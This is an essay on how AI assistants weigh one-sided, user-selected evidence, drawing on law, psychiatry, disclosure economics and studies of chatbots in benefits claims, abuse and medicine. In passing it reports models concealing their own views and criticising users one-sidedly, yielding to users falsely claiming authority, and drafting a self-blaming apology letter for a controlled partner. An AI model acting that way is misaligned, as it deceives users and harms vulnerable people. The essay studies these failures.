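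The assistant's questions have to be easy to see. In one of Sayres and colleagues' studies, the assistant scattered its questions through long answers, and only one person in ten answered any directly. Another participant took them for "rhetorical questions". For the 130-person trial, the researchers put the questions in the main column of the screen and the best answer so far in a column beside it. That trial changed both the layout and the model's behaviour, so it can't show which change people liked.

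A provisional answer might also bias what follows. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models did better when they clarified first than when they attempted an answer early in a conversation. Fang and colleagues' results are more reassuring about capable models. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right one 20% of the time and a right one to a wrong one less than 2% of the time. Its final score was 95%, level with its score when it had to wait before answering. However, the models kept receiving evidence whether or not anyone was satisfied with their first answer.

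The same assumption matters when the assistant relies on users to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran a version of their factual test in which the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. With a medium word budget on Llama-3.1-8B, their method asked fewer than two questions per conversation, down from about four, and scored slightly higher. Answering first is often better when users can easily correct a wrong answer.

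A user who asks about a film will notice if the assistant answers about a different one. But a user wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may find out only when it gets worse, and a user who hoped to hear that their partner was at fault in a quarrel has little reason to correct an assistant that agrees. For symptoms and quarrels, the assistant should therefore ask its question before giving the part of the answer that the user couldn't or wouldn't correct.

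## The case for withholding a verdict

The assistant can't get the partner's own account of the three hostile messages by asking the user clarifying questions. Under the value-of-information rule, an assistant with no useful questions left gives the best answer it can. The case for abstention is that some verdicts would still be illegitimate, even if the assistant were more confident in them.

An assistant that is 80% sure a film came out in 1947 can say "probably 1947" without wronging anyone. Now suppose that four in five people who send messages like these three are controlling. "Your partner is probably controlling" would be just as likely to be true, but the 80% figure comes from other people's partners, and the person being judged has had no chance to explain. Law and psychiatry both have rules against judging people this way.

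### Hearing the other side

The first rule is that an official or judge must not decide against someone who has had no chance to answer. Lawyers call it *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "let the other side be heard". *Why Do We Have Rules of Procedural Fairness?* (Edelman, 2015), by an Australian judge, discusses three possible reasons for the rule.

The most common reason for hearing both sides is that it makes an accurate decision more likely. Edelman quotes an English judge, Megarry, on the many "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". Another possible reason is that the public accepts decisions more readily when the procedure is fair. The third is that dignity requires giving people a say in serious decisions about them, even if nothing they say could change the result. Judges once illustrated this with the book of Genesis, in which God questions Adam before passing sentence, although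 an omniscient God had nothing to learn from the answer.

Accuracy and dignity conflict when the result is already certain. Edelman imagines a criminal trial held without the accused's knowledge, in which video, fingerprints and DNA leave no doubt of guilt. A second trial would add nothing to accuracy, but Edelman argues that the accused must still have one. The UK Supreme Court gave weight to dignity in 2013, in the case of a prisoner, Osborn. The authorities had returned him to prison on the day of his release for allegedly breaking a curfew, and he blamed the prison for letting him out late. The parole board refused him an oral hearing. The court held that if fairness requires a hearing, a decision made without one "is unfair and cannot stand". But in 2015 Parliament told courts not to overturn a decision if the outcome would very probably have been much the same.

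If accuracy is the only reason for the rule, an assistant may give its verdict on the partner once it is confident enough, but confidence isn't enough if dignity matters too.

The rule restrains people who have power over someone's rights, so it fits a private adviser badly. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel and takes that side does the other person no legal harm, and lawyers routinely advise clients on the client's own account. The partner can ignore whatever the assistant says, and contacting the partner for a reply could put a frightened user in danger. But users know a friend is loyal to them and can allow for that loyalty. *Same violence, different answer* warns that a chatbot can lend one partner's version "the authority of an apparently neutral machine".

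The assistant should respect the user's dignity as well as the partner's. Edelman cites the view that respecting people means treating their testimony on serious matters, at least provisionally, as given in good faith. An assistant that treats a frightened user with suspicion fails to show that respect, just as it would if it condemned the partner.

### The Goldwater Rule

In 1964, *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president, was psychologically fit for office. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*, 2,417 replied and 1,189 of them called him unfit. That was about half of those who replied, but less than 10% of those asked. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

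The American Psychiatric Association, which is separate from the psychologists' association whose ethics code appeared earlier, has had a rule against such statements since 1973. *The Goldwater Rule* allows psychiatrists who are asked about a public figure to share general expertise about psychiatric issues, but prohibits them from offering a professional opinion on that person without having examined them and obtained proper authorization.

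Of these two conditions, examination makes the opinion more accurate, while authorization protects the person's control over who assesses them. Even a correct diagnosis from television footage would therefore break the rule. The association hasn't always given such reasons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a critique complaining that Maria Oquendo, the association's president in 2016–17, called breaking the rule "irresponsible, potentially stigmatizing, and definitely unethical" but never explained why.

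Read literally, the rule doesn't apply to the three messages. It covers psychiatrists who speak publicly about public figures, but the user's partner is a private person and the reply goes only to the user. A user also has much stronger grounds to ask for an opinion about someone they live with than a voter has to ask for a diagnosis of a candidate. The psychologists' code is a closer match because it allows a limited opinion based on records.

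An assistant can still adopt the distinction between general expertise and an opinion on a particular person. It can explain what coercive control is and how it differs from an ugly quarrel, but decline to say that the user's partner has a personality disorder. When users ask about their own symptoms, the authorization condition is met because they have requested the opinion themselves, so the only objection to a verdict is that there may be too little evidence.

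### Unemployment claims with facts missing

Public officials face limited evidence every day and have formal procedures for handling it, so their work is a good test of whether AI systems withhold judgment when they should. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied unemployment insurance claims, where premature decisions have done great harm. Michigan's automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light.

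The Stanford researchers worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them access to its training material for adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado law, 111 of which contained everything needed for an answer. For the other 139, they started from a complete scenario and removed one to four critical facts, so that the right response was "inconclusive".

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Newer models have since overtaken the first three. Each system received the same statutes and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and places them in the model's context window. They then repeated the test on three of the systems with stronger instructions.

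| System | Complete cases | Facts missing | Complete, stronger instructions | Facts missing, stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the systems handled an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases correctly. They did worst when one fact was missing. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM handled 7% of those cases correctly. GPT 5.2 handled 70% correctly when four facts were missing.

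The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. In a real claim, such an error would leave an unemployed worker without income. A false approval also does harm because the agency may later demand the money back.

The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and never mentioned "inconclusive" as an option, so some of the failure may have come from following instructions. The result is still relevant to consumer assistants, because people who ask whether they qualify for a benefit also tend to want a yes or no.

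The stronger instructions told the models to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the missing facts, and to check every requirement in the statute. GPT 5.2 then got about 83 more of the incomplete cases right, but about 19 fewer of the complete ones. Gemini 3 lost only two points on complete cases, and Sonnet 4.5 gained six, though Sonnet still decided most of the cases it should have left open. GPT 5.2 withheld even more verdicts it should have given when the researchers had it use established reasoning techniques and told it to look for gaps. With Tree-of-Thoughts, which has a model explore several lines of reasoning, it correctly deferred in 96% of incomplete cases but got only 53% of complete ones right.

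Stronger instructions are worthwhile only if facts are missing often enough. Based on GPT 5.2's figures, they help only when more than about 22% of cases are incomplete, if every error counts equally. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, so an unemployment office is well above that threshold. A consumer assistant also answers many questions that need no further facts, so the same instructions could make it worse overall.

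### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own method is called SPEC, for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It makes the model list what a decision requires before it decides anything. They define the gap in the information as:

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by the facts F in q}

Here q is the description of the case and F is the set of facts stated in it. R is the set of requirements that the system draws from the statutes, official guides and case law, and r is any one of them. The system should decide only if G is empty. Otherwise it should answer "inconclusive" and list what is in G.

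In one example, a worker quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job pays $32 to $38. The worker qualifies only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected and did not accept the new terms. The description doesn't mention an objection, so that requirement belongs in G.

In the formula, G has to mean only the requirements that the facts leave open. If the worker had openly welcomed the pay cut, the requirement to object would also be "not satisfied", but the right answer would be a denial. SPEC evidently works this way, since it decided 90% of the ineligible cases correctly.

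The method runs in stages. An "agent" here is a language model working under its own instructions.

1. A planning model reads the question and writes instructions for the later stages that fit the legal issue.
2. The retrieval stage collects every relevant passage in full and draws no conclusions.
3. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from earlier cases. It makes no assessment of the claim.
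4. The second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks the item as satisfied, quoting the supporting words, or as unaddressed, and then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical. A claim of serious misconduct, for instance, needs details of frequency, extent and intent.
5. The third agent reviews this work and can overturn it. For each gap, it considers whether the stated facts reasonably imply the missing one and whether the gap would really change the outcome.
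6. If no critical gap remains, the system gives a decision. If one does, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the facts that someone needs to find.

Running on Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. The same model had scored 42% overall with the ordinary prompt and 64% with stronger instructions. Much of the gain beyond 64% came from the checklist itself, because a single agent doing all three jobs reached 78%. Independent review also mattered, since accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70% without a separate supervisor.

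Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in real adjudication, where more cases are incomplete. It would grow in most of their comparisons but not in the closest one, with GPT 5.2 given stronger instructions. If 87% of cases lacked a critical fact, GPT 5.2 would score about 87% overall with those instructions, and SPEC's lead would shrink from nine points to two. They also acknowledge that real gaps are messier than deleted sentences, since accounts conflict and people dispute which facts matter.

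All of this concerns officials who decide whether someone gets paid. Unlike a person alone with a chatbot, they have a written list of requirements, they can question both the worker and the employer, and a finding of "inconclusive" sends the case back for more fact-finding.

The checklist carries over best to questions that have an official list of requirements. An assistant could tell the worker with the pay cut that the claim depends on having objected, and the worker could then look for the email that proves it. If the assistant instead said without good grounds that the worker was ineligible, the worker might not apply.

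SPEC's checklist carries over poorly to quarrels, because no statute lists what one partner must have done to be in the wrong. SPEC also treats any statement as established unless another stated fact contradicts it, which is reasonable when the file includes the employer's version. When the file contains only the user's account, nothing contradicts it, and every item on the checklist could be met even if the user selected the facts badly.

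### Declining the verdict and still helping

An assistant can withhold a verdict and still do nearly everything else the user needs. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI's reason was that the decision belongs to the user, which would be true even if ChatGPT had seen every message the couple ever sent. A shortage of evidence is a separate reason for withholding a verdict, and it also applies to questions of fact or blame.

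For the user with three hostile messages, the assistant could explain how the law where the user lives treats harassment and controlling behaviour. It could list what a lawyer or domestic violence advocate would ask about, such as dates, threats and what happens after a refusal. If the user feels safe raising the subject, it could help prepare a conversation that starts from what the messages said and gives the partner a chance to respond. It could give a tenant or an unemployed worker the relevant rules, a list of documents to find and a draft letter asking the landlord or agency for its reasons.

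Some kinds of help, however, imply a verdict. *Same violence, different answer* tested seven models with messages written as if from a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her location. She asked for a letter apologising for having refused and saying that it was all her fault. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it, in 504 attempts each across nine languages. The other five models wrote some version in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. Two-thirds of these letters came in replies that also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash called his argument manipulation and then drafted a letter saying that she would turn on location sharing. An assistant that drafted the letter without giving a verdict on his behaviour would still have taken his side.

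### When there is only one account

An assistant that must hear the other side before judging can fail the people who most need help. Abuse often happens without witnesses, and a swindler will not give an honest account of the swindle. The person asking may have only their own word and a few screenshots. If the assistant responds that there are two sides to every story, it may confirm what the abuser has been telling them.

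The apology letter shows how this happens. The woman's account is one-sided, but slanted against herself, because she has come to believe that refusing was wrong. A neutral reply would leave that belief in place. *Same violence, different answer* sets a different standard, based on World Health Organization guidance for health workers, in which the reply should name the control, tell her that she is not to blame, and treat the decision as hers. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), a study of abuse carried out through phones and other technology, survivors preferred empathetic, encouraging replies to neutral or detached ones. This preference doesn't show which replies keep people safer, but someone who feels dismissed may well stop asking for help.

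The best answer to this objection is that safety advice needs less proof than a finding of fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety advice does 1 unit of harm if it is needless and prevents 50 if the partner is dangerous. It is then worth giving once the chance of danger passes 1 in 51, or about 2%. Suppose also that calling the partner abusive does 10 units of good if true and 30 of harm if false. That verdict needs a probability above 75%. In the earlier calculation, three messages picked as the worst of 40 raised the probability from 50% to only 56%, which is more than enough for safety advice but too little for the verdict. Someone who rejects the verdict at any probability on grounds of dignity can still accept the 2% threshold for safety advice.

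Courts already make this distinction. *Ex Parte Domestic Violence Orders of Protection* (Taylor, Stoilkov and Greco, 2008) reports that every American state has a law protecting victims of domestic violence, usually with two stages. A judge can first issue a short emergency order after hearing only the person who asks for it. The accused then gets notice and a full hearing before any longer order. In Tennessee, according to CTAS's *Ex Parte Protective Orders and Standard Orders of Protection*, the hearing must take place within 15 days of the accused receiving the emergency order, and the judge can extend the order only after finding the allegations more likely true than not. Courts in England and Wales can also make orders before notifying the accused, and the *Family Law Act 1996* requires them to consider the risk of significant harm if they don't act immediately.

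Low standards of proof also harm people. Taylor and colleagues describe a composite case from their legal clinic in which a husband, a tall and sturdily built jailer, argued with his much smaller wife about divorce. The next day he obtained an emergency order by saying he was afraid of her. The order forced her out of the house and gave him the children until the clinic had it dissolved.

An assistant should therefore require stronger evidence the more its advice could harm the absent person. Telling the user how to reach a domestic violence service, or telling a possible fraud victim to stop sending money and call the bank, would do an innocent person no harm that an apology couldn't repair. Advice to change the locks or leave with the children could harm that person seriously, so unless someone is in immediate danger, the assistant should first refer the user to an advocate or lawyer.

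An assistant can withhold a verdict on the partner and still comment on what the partner did. Insisting on seeing someone's location at all times is controlling behaviour, and an assistant that has read the demand can say so without judging the rest of the relationship.

The person asking may also be the abuser. *Weaponising AI*, an episode of the Australian news podcast 7am, describes abusers who feed intimate details about their partners into ChatGPT to produce "performance reviews" that shame and control them. An abuser could use a verdict against their partner in the same way, but would gain very little from a helpline number.

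## The case for treating the user's selection as evidence

An assistant can learn something about messages it never saw from the user's choice of which ones to show. Someone who thinks their partner is dangerous, and who has the whole correspondence on their phone, will probably show the worst of it. If the worst they show is three insults, the rest probably doesn't include a death threat. An assistant that withholds a verdict treats the user's choice only as a flaw in the evidence.

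Economists have studied this kind of inference for more than forty years, mostly in cases where sellers know more than buyers. Their results help show when a missing item is informative and how easily the inference fails.

### How silence can give the answer away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove any true claim about a product will reveal everything, including bad news. Economists call this *unravelling*.

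Suppose a product has one of five equally likely quality levels, and the seller can prove the level at no cost. The buyer pays according to the level they expect.

1. If every seller stays silent, the buyer expects the average, which is 3. A seller at level 5 does better by proving it.
2. The silent sellers are now at levels 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5, so a seller at level 4 does better by proving it.
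3. That leaves levels 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and level 3 speaks up.
4. Levels 1 and 2 average 1.5, and level 2 speaks up.
5. Only level 1 is left, so silence means level 1.

No seller admits to level 1, but the buyer infers it from the seller's silence, because anyone with better news would have shared it. By the same logic, if a freelancer says a client approved the work and pastes in the whole email thread except the approval, the client probably didn't approve it.

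The argument also needs a buyer who responds to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies buyers who can choose between only a few actions. In the five-level example, suppose the buyer either buys or doesn't, and buys only when the expected level is at least 4. Sellers at levels 3, 4 and 5 can all prove that their product is "at least 3". The average of those levels is 4, so the buyer buys, and none of the sellers gains by proving more. The level 3 seller makes a sale it would have lost under full disclosure.

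If an assistant gives only a yes-or-no verdict, users can also select just enough evidence to get the answer they want. If it answers in degrees, a user with a strong case has a reason to show all of it. Few users will plan their evidence this carefully, though.

### When people have nothing to show

Unravelling fails if some sellers have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, traces this result to Ronald Dye's 1985 work.

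Suppose 100 sellers are spread evenly over the five levels, and only half of those at each level have any evidence. The 50 without evidence have to stay silent, and their average level is 3. The ten sellers who could prove level 1 and the ten who could prove level 2 also stay silent. That makes 70 silent sellers, whose levels add up to 150 + 10 + 20 = 180, for an average of about 2.57. The process stops there because a seller who can prove level 3 gains by doing so, while one who can prove level 2 would lose.

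| Sellers with evidence | Levels that hide it | What silence means | Silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 | 64% |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 | 29% |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.94 | 4% |

When half of the sellers have evidence, 71% of those who stay silent have none to withhold. Silence is still slightly bad news, but a buyer can infer very little from it about any one seller.

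Users may also withhold evidence they have because producing it is too risky or too much work. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), complete unravelling is possible only if disclosure never leaves a sender worse off than being taken for the worst type. Some users would rather let the assistant think badly of their case than upload medical records to a company they don't trust, or scroll back through months of messages on a phone that their partner checks.

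A seller cares only about what the buyer believes, like the sender in Jiang's model, whose reward depends on the receiver's action and not on the truth. Someone who wants support for their side of an argument with their partner has roughly the same incentive, but a patient with a rash doesn't, because a wrong answer hurts the patient. A symptom missing from the patient's description is therefore much weaker evidence of concealment than an inspection report missing from a house sale.

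A missing item counts against users only if they probably had it and knew it mattered. For example, a tenant says they paid last month's rent but doesn't show a payment record. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant starts at even odds that the tenant paid, that a tenant who didn't pay can never show a record, and that 90% of people who have a record and know it matters will include it.

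| Tenants who paid | Chance of showing a record | Odds against payment if no record appears | Probability of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% have a record and all know it matters | 0.81 | 5.3 to 1 | 16% |
| 90% have a record but few know it matters, so only 20% of those who have one include it | 0.18 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| Most paid cash; 10% have a receipt and all know it matters | 0.09 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |

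An assistant can infer almost nothing from a tenant's missing bank record before asking for it. If the tenant changes the subject after the assistant has asked and explained why the record matters, the assistant can infer a good deal more. It can infer less if the tenant says they paid in cash. This is a reason to ask before drawing any conclusion from missing evidence.

The three hostile messages only partly pass this test. The user has the correspondence and surely knows that a death threat matters, so if the user shows no death threat, that is some evidence that the partner never wrote one. But people also make threats aloud, and the user may have deleted the worst messages or shown only the latest. The inference covers only what the partner put in writing, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about the relationship.

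### How people handle what they can't see

Experiments suggest that many people don't make these allowances by instinct, so a model that learned from human writing may not have picked up the habit. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could share private information with a receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so in line with these beliefs. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

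In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested selection neglect in the laboratory. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

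In one round, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a good guess for each was 70. The right estimate was therefore (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110, but averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The 74 people in this condition answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus two 70s, and answered 110 on average.

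Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 on average, but most participants were close to one end of the scale or the other. For 60% of participants, the most frequent answer scored either 0 or 1.

Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that many participants never thought about the hidden numbers, rather than struggling with the arithmetic of correcting for selection. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though working out the hidden ones was no harder. It fell by about half when a line on the screen reminded people of the numbers they couldn't see. Feedback after each round didn't help, unlike in Jin and colleagues' study.

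The reminder gives some reason to think an assistant can help by mentioning what it hasn't seen, because users can also overlook the evidence they left out. Someone who has reread three cruel messages all evening may have stopped thinking about the other thirty-seven. But these participants knew exactly how the computer chose the numbers, while an assistant usually has to guess how the user chose the evidence.

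### Vigilance in language models

Psychologists use the term *epistemic vigilance* for judging what someone says by the speaker's competence and motives, and by how well the claim fits what is already known. A vigilant listener also accepts good information, so vigilance is not the same as distrust.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, both of which now have newer versions. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choose a software fix that closed a security hole. Another model, with a hidden aim to either help or mislead them, sent them advice. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Misleading advice cut this by 41 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

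When asked, the models could tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and the helpful ones 0.54, but they didn't apply that judgement while doing the task. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wu and others, in which models accounted for a speaker's incentives well in controlled tests but less well in realistic material such as online advertising.

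A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points, and a more elaborate method recovered 36. That method uses separate queries to extract the action the adviser recommends, rate that action with the adviser's words hidden, and choose an action as if there were no adviser. A program updates a trust score after each rating and follows the adviser only if the score exceeds the model's estimated chance of succeeding alone.

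Both remedies also rejected good advice, which lowered performance by 16 or 17 points when the adviser was honest. In the second method, trust starts at 0.5 and one rating of 0.54 raises it only to about 0.57, so a model that expects to succeed 70% of the time alone will still ignore the adviser. An assistant that confident in its first impression would give an honest user little chance to change it.

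Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this trade-off directly. They had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models to questions with known answers, and used identical pressure whether the user was right or wrong. Two numbers summarise the results:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is how often the model gives way to users who are right, F is how often it gives way to users who are wrong, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling users who are right from users who are wrong. A higher c means it is less likely to give way, whether the user is right or wrong.

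For example, a model that gives way to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Suppose a new instruction cuts those shares to 50% and 5%. The model now gives way less often to both groups, which raises c to 0.82, but d′ is almost unchanged at 1.64, so the model is no better at telling who is right.

That is roughly what happened when Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only on evidence that held up when rechecked. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of giving way to wrong users who claimed authority fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting right users' corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. Its d′, which measures how well it told right users from wrong ones, improved, partly because it had been giving way to nearly everyone. GPT-6 Luna gave way less to both groups and was no better at telling them apart.

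Without that instruction, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't open made five of the seven models more likely to give way. It also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling what was correct from what wasn't. Users can easily make similar claims about a quarrel, such as "My therapist has read everything and agrees with me." That may be true, but the assistant can't see what the therapist read.

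Models can also be selective about the evidence they are given. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports a small pilot in which models read two original mystery stories, chose the key sentences and named the people involved in the crime. Of the 70 runs, 67 could be scored. In the second story, one sentence cast suspicion on a character and the sentence next to it pointed to an alibi. In the 37 scorable runs of that story, models chose the suspicious sentence 25 times and never chose the alibi. In 31 runs, they named the same three innocent people.

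Two stories can't establish a general habit, and their writers meant to mislead the reader. Still, if a model overlooks an alibi in the text it has been given, showing it the whole correspondence may not be enough to protect the absent partner.

No published study appears to test the main question here, which is whether a model accounts for cherry-picking when a user supplies the evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses fictional cases to examine how models handle unreliable sources, dependent evidence and conflicting information, but it mentions selective presentation only as a way someone might misuse the findings. The audits of ranked search results came closer, but the user didn't choose the documents in those audits.

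Researchers could easily test this directly by showing a model the same three messages and telling it either that the user drew them at random or that the user picked the worst three of 40. In the earlier calculation, that difference in selection cut the messages' weight as evidence from 125:1 to about 1.3:1. Researchers could then show the model the messages without saying how they were chosen, and see which of the two earlier answers its response resembles.

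### Statements against the speaker's interest

What a user chooses to show can also make them more believable. If someone asks whether their partner is abusive and includes a message in which they themselves threatened to break the partner's phone, they have shared evidence that a person trying to get the assistant on their side would have left out.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a philosopher's proposal for rules on how AI systems should form and express beliefs, would give extra weight to statements like this. The statement must be genuine and put the speaker at a disadvantage that bears on their reliability. The assistant also needs enough context to judge that disadvantage. If it can't, it should tell the user that it is unsure.

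These conditions matter because people can admit a small fault to win trust for a larger claim. Loi cites Robert Cialdini, who advises persuaders to mention a weakness before their strengths. A user following the same advice might admit to shouting during an argument but not to breaking a door.

A confession can also be sincere but mistaken. The woman who asked for help apologising for refusing to share her location was speaking against her own interest, but she was wrong to blame herself. An assistant should trust a user's admission of an awkward fact ("I refused") more than their harsh judgment of themselves ("it was all my fault"), especially when the other person may have taught them to blame themselves.

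Models may not apply the idea well yet. In a preregistered study that Loi summarises, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of arguments from 0 to 1. A national-security argument scored 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored about the same with either attribution. An anti-war group making a national-security argument could be admitting something against its own position, or the label could be false. The model's written assessment raised doubts about the label. That doubt is fair, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. Loi wants systems to judge separately whether the attribution is plausible, whether the source is credible and whether the argument is good.

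Loi also warns against basing expectations about a speaker on stereotypes. An assistant that assumes jealous wives exaggerate, or that poor tenants don't pay, will treat every gap in the evidence as confirmation.

### Honest users under suspicion

An assistant that draws conclusions from missing evidence will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes will hurt honest people who have little to show. This happens even when its reasoning is perfect. In the example where half of the sellers have evidence, those without it have an average level of 3, but the buyer treats them as 2.57. A buyer who has heard only of unravelling would treat them as 1.

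A rule that penalises omissions would harm some users more than others. Lay people do worse than lawyers at reporting legally relevant facts, so such a rule would favour people who already know what to include. It would also favour people with bank statements over those who get paid in cash, and confident writers over people who are frightened or using a second language.

Ignoring how users select evidence isn't fair either, because it rewards those who select most skilfully and harms the absent partner. It can also mislead honest users who showed only the messages that hurt most.

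This suggests a distinction that answers much of the objection. The assistant can discount the three messages as a measure of how often the partner is cruel without suspecting the user of anything, because it only has to recognise that people tend to show what upset them. Concluding that the user is hiding something requires it to assume that other evidence exists, that the user has it and that the user knows it matters. The assistant should therefore discount the messages routinely but rarely conclude that the user is hiding something, at least until it has asked.

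The assistant also has to decide whether to tell the user that it is giving the messages less weight. It could do so silently and produce a noncommittal answer, which avoids an awkward sentence, but the user can't correct an assumption they don't know about. A user who pasted in a typical week would get the same answer as one who had searched two years of messages for the worst ones.

Models already leave some judgements of this kind unstated. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) found that a model can settle on one of two conflicting documents and present the result as ordinary fact. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models advising on contested questions concealed their own competing view 85% of the time when their advice argued against the user's position. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they privately disagreed with it, compared with 16% when they agreed.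 Neither study examined user-selected evidence, but a model that behaves this way could also doubt a user's account without saying so.

If the assistant says openly that it is discounting the evidence, the user can respond. For the three messages, the assistant might add to its answer: "I can't tell from three messages how often this happens. Does your partner write like this most weeks, or was this an unusually bad one?"

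When an assistant points out that the user chose the evidence, it should describe the sample without commenting on the user's motives. "You may have picked the worst ones" is an accusation, even if it's true. If the evidence concerns the user's partner, the assistant also shouldn't weaken its safety advice because the evidence was selected, since that advice needs far less proof than a verdict on the partner.

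A dishonest user can exploit this openness by replying that the messages are typical. The assistant can't check that claim, just as the models in Basta and colleagues' experiment couldn't open the textbook. But it can make its answer conditional: "If most weeks are like this, it's a pattern of contempt, and I'd take it seriously." The user may still leave out the condition when showing the answer to their partner.

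## Why people leave things out, and whether they supply them when asked

How an assistant should respond to a missing fact depends on why the user left it out. A tenant who didn't know that the date on an eviction notice mattered will give it when asked. A tenant who left it out because it ruins the case may dodge the question or give a false date, and an assistant that believes the false date is more misinformed than before it asked. An assistant therefore has more reason to ask when the omission is innocent, and more reason to discount what the user has shown when it is strategic. Many people fit neither description because they know that a fact matters and would benefit from sharing it, but are embarrassed or don't trust whoever is asking.

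### People with nothing to hide

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well ordinary people get medical help from a chatbot (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until all three agreed on the right next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

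The Oxford-led team then had 1,298 adults in the UK play the patient in one or two scenarios each. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing a next step and worse at naming a condition.

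What patients left out explains less than half of this gap, though later papers tend to blame the gap on it. The models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, or about 69% on average. So of the 60 points between 95% and 34.5%, about 26 were lost because the model didn't name a relevant condition. The other 34 were lost because participants didn't include the right suggestion in their final answer. Even the 26 aren't all due to omission, since the models sometimes misread what people wrote. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

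To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and in the other nine the user added none. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

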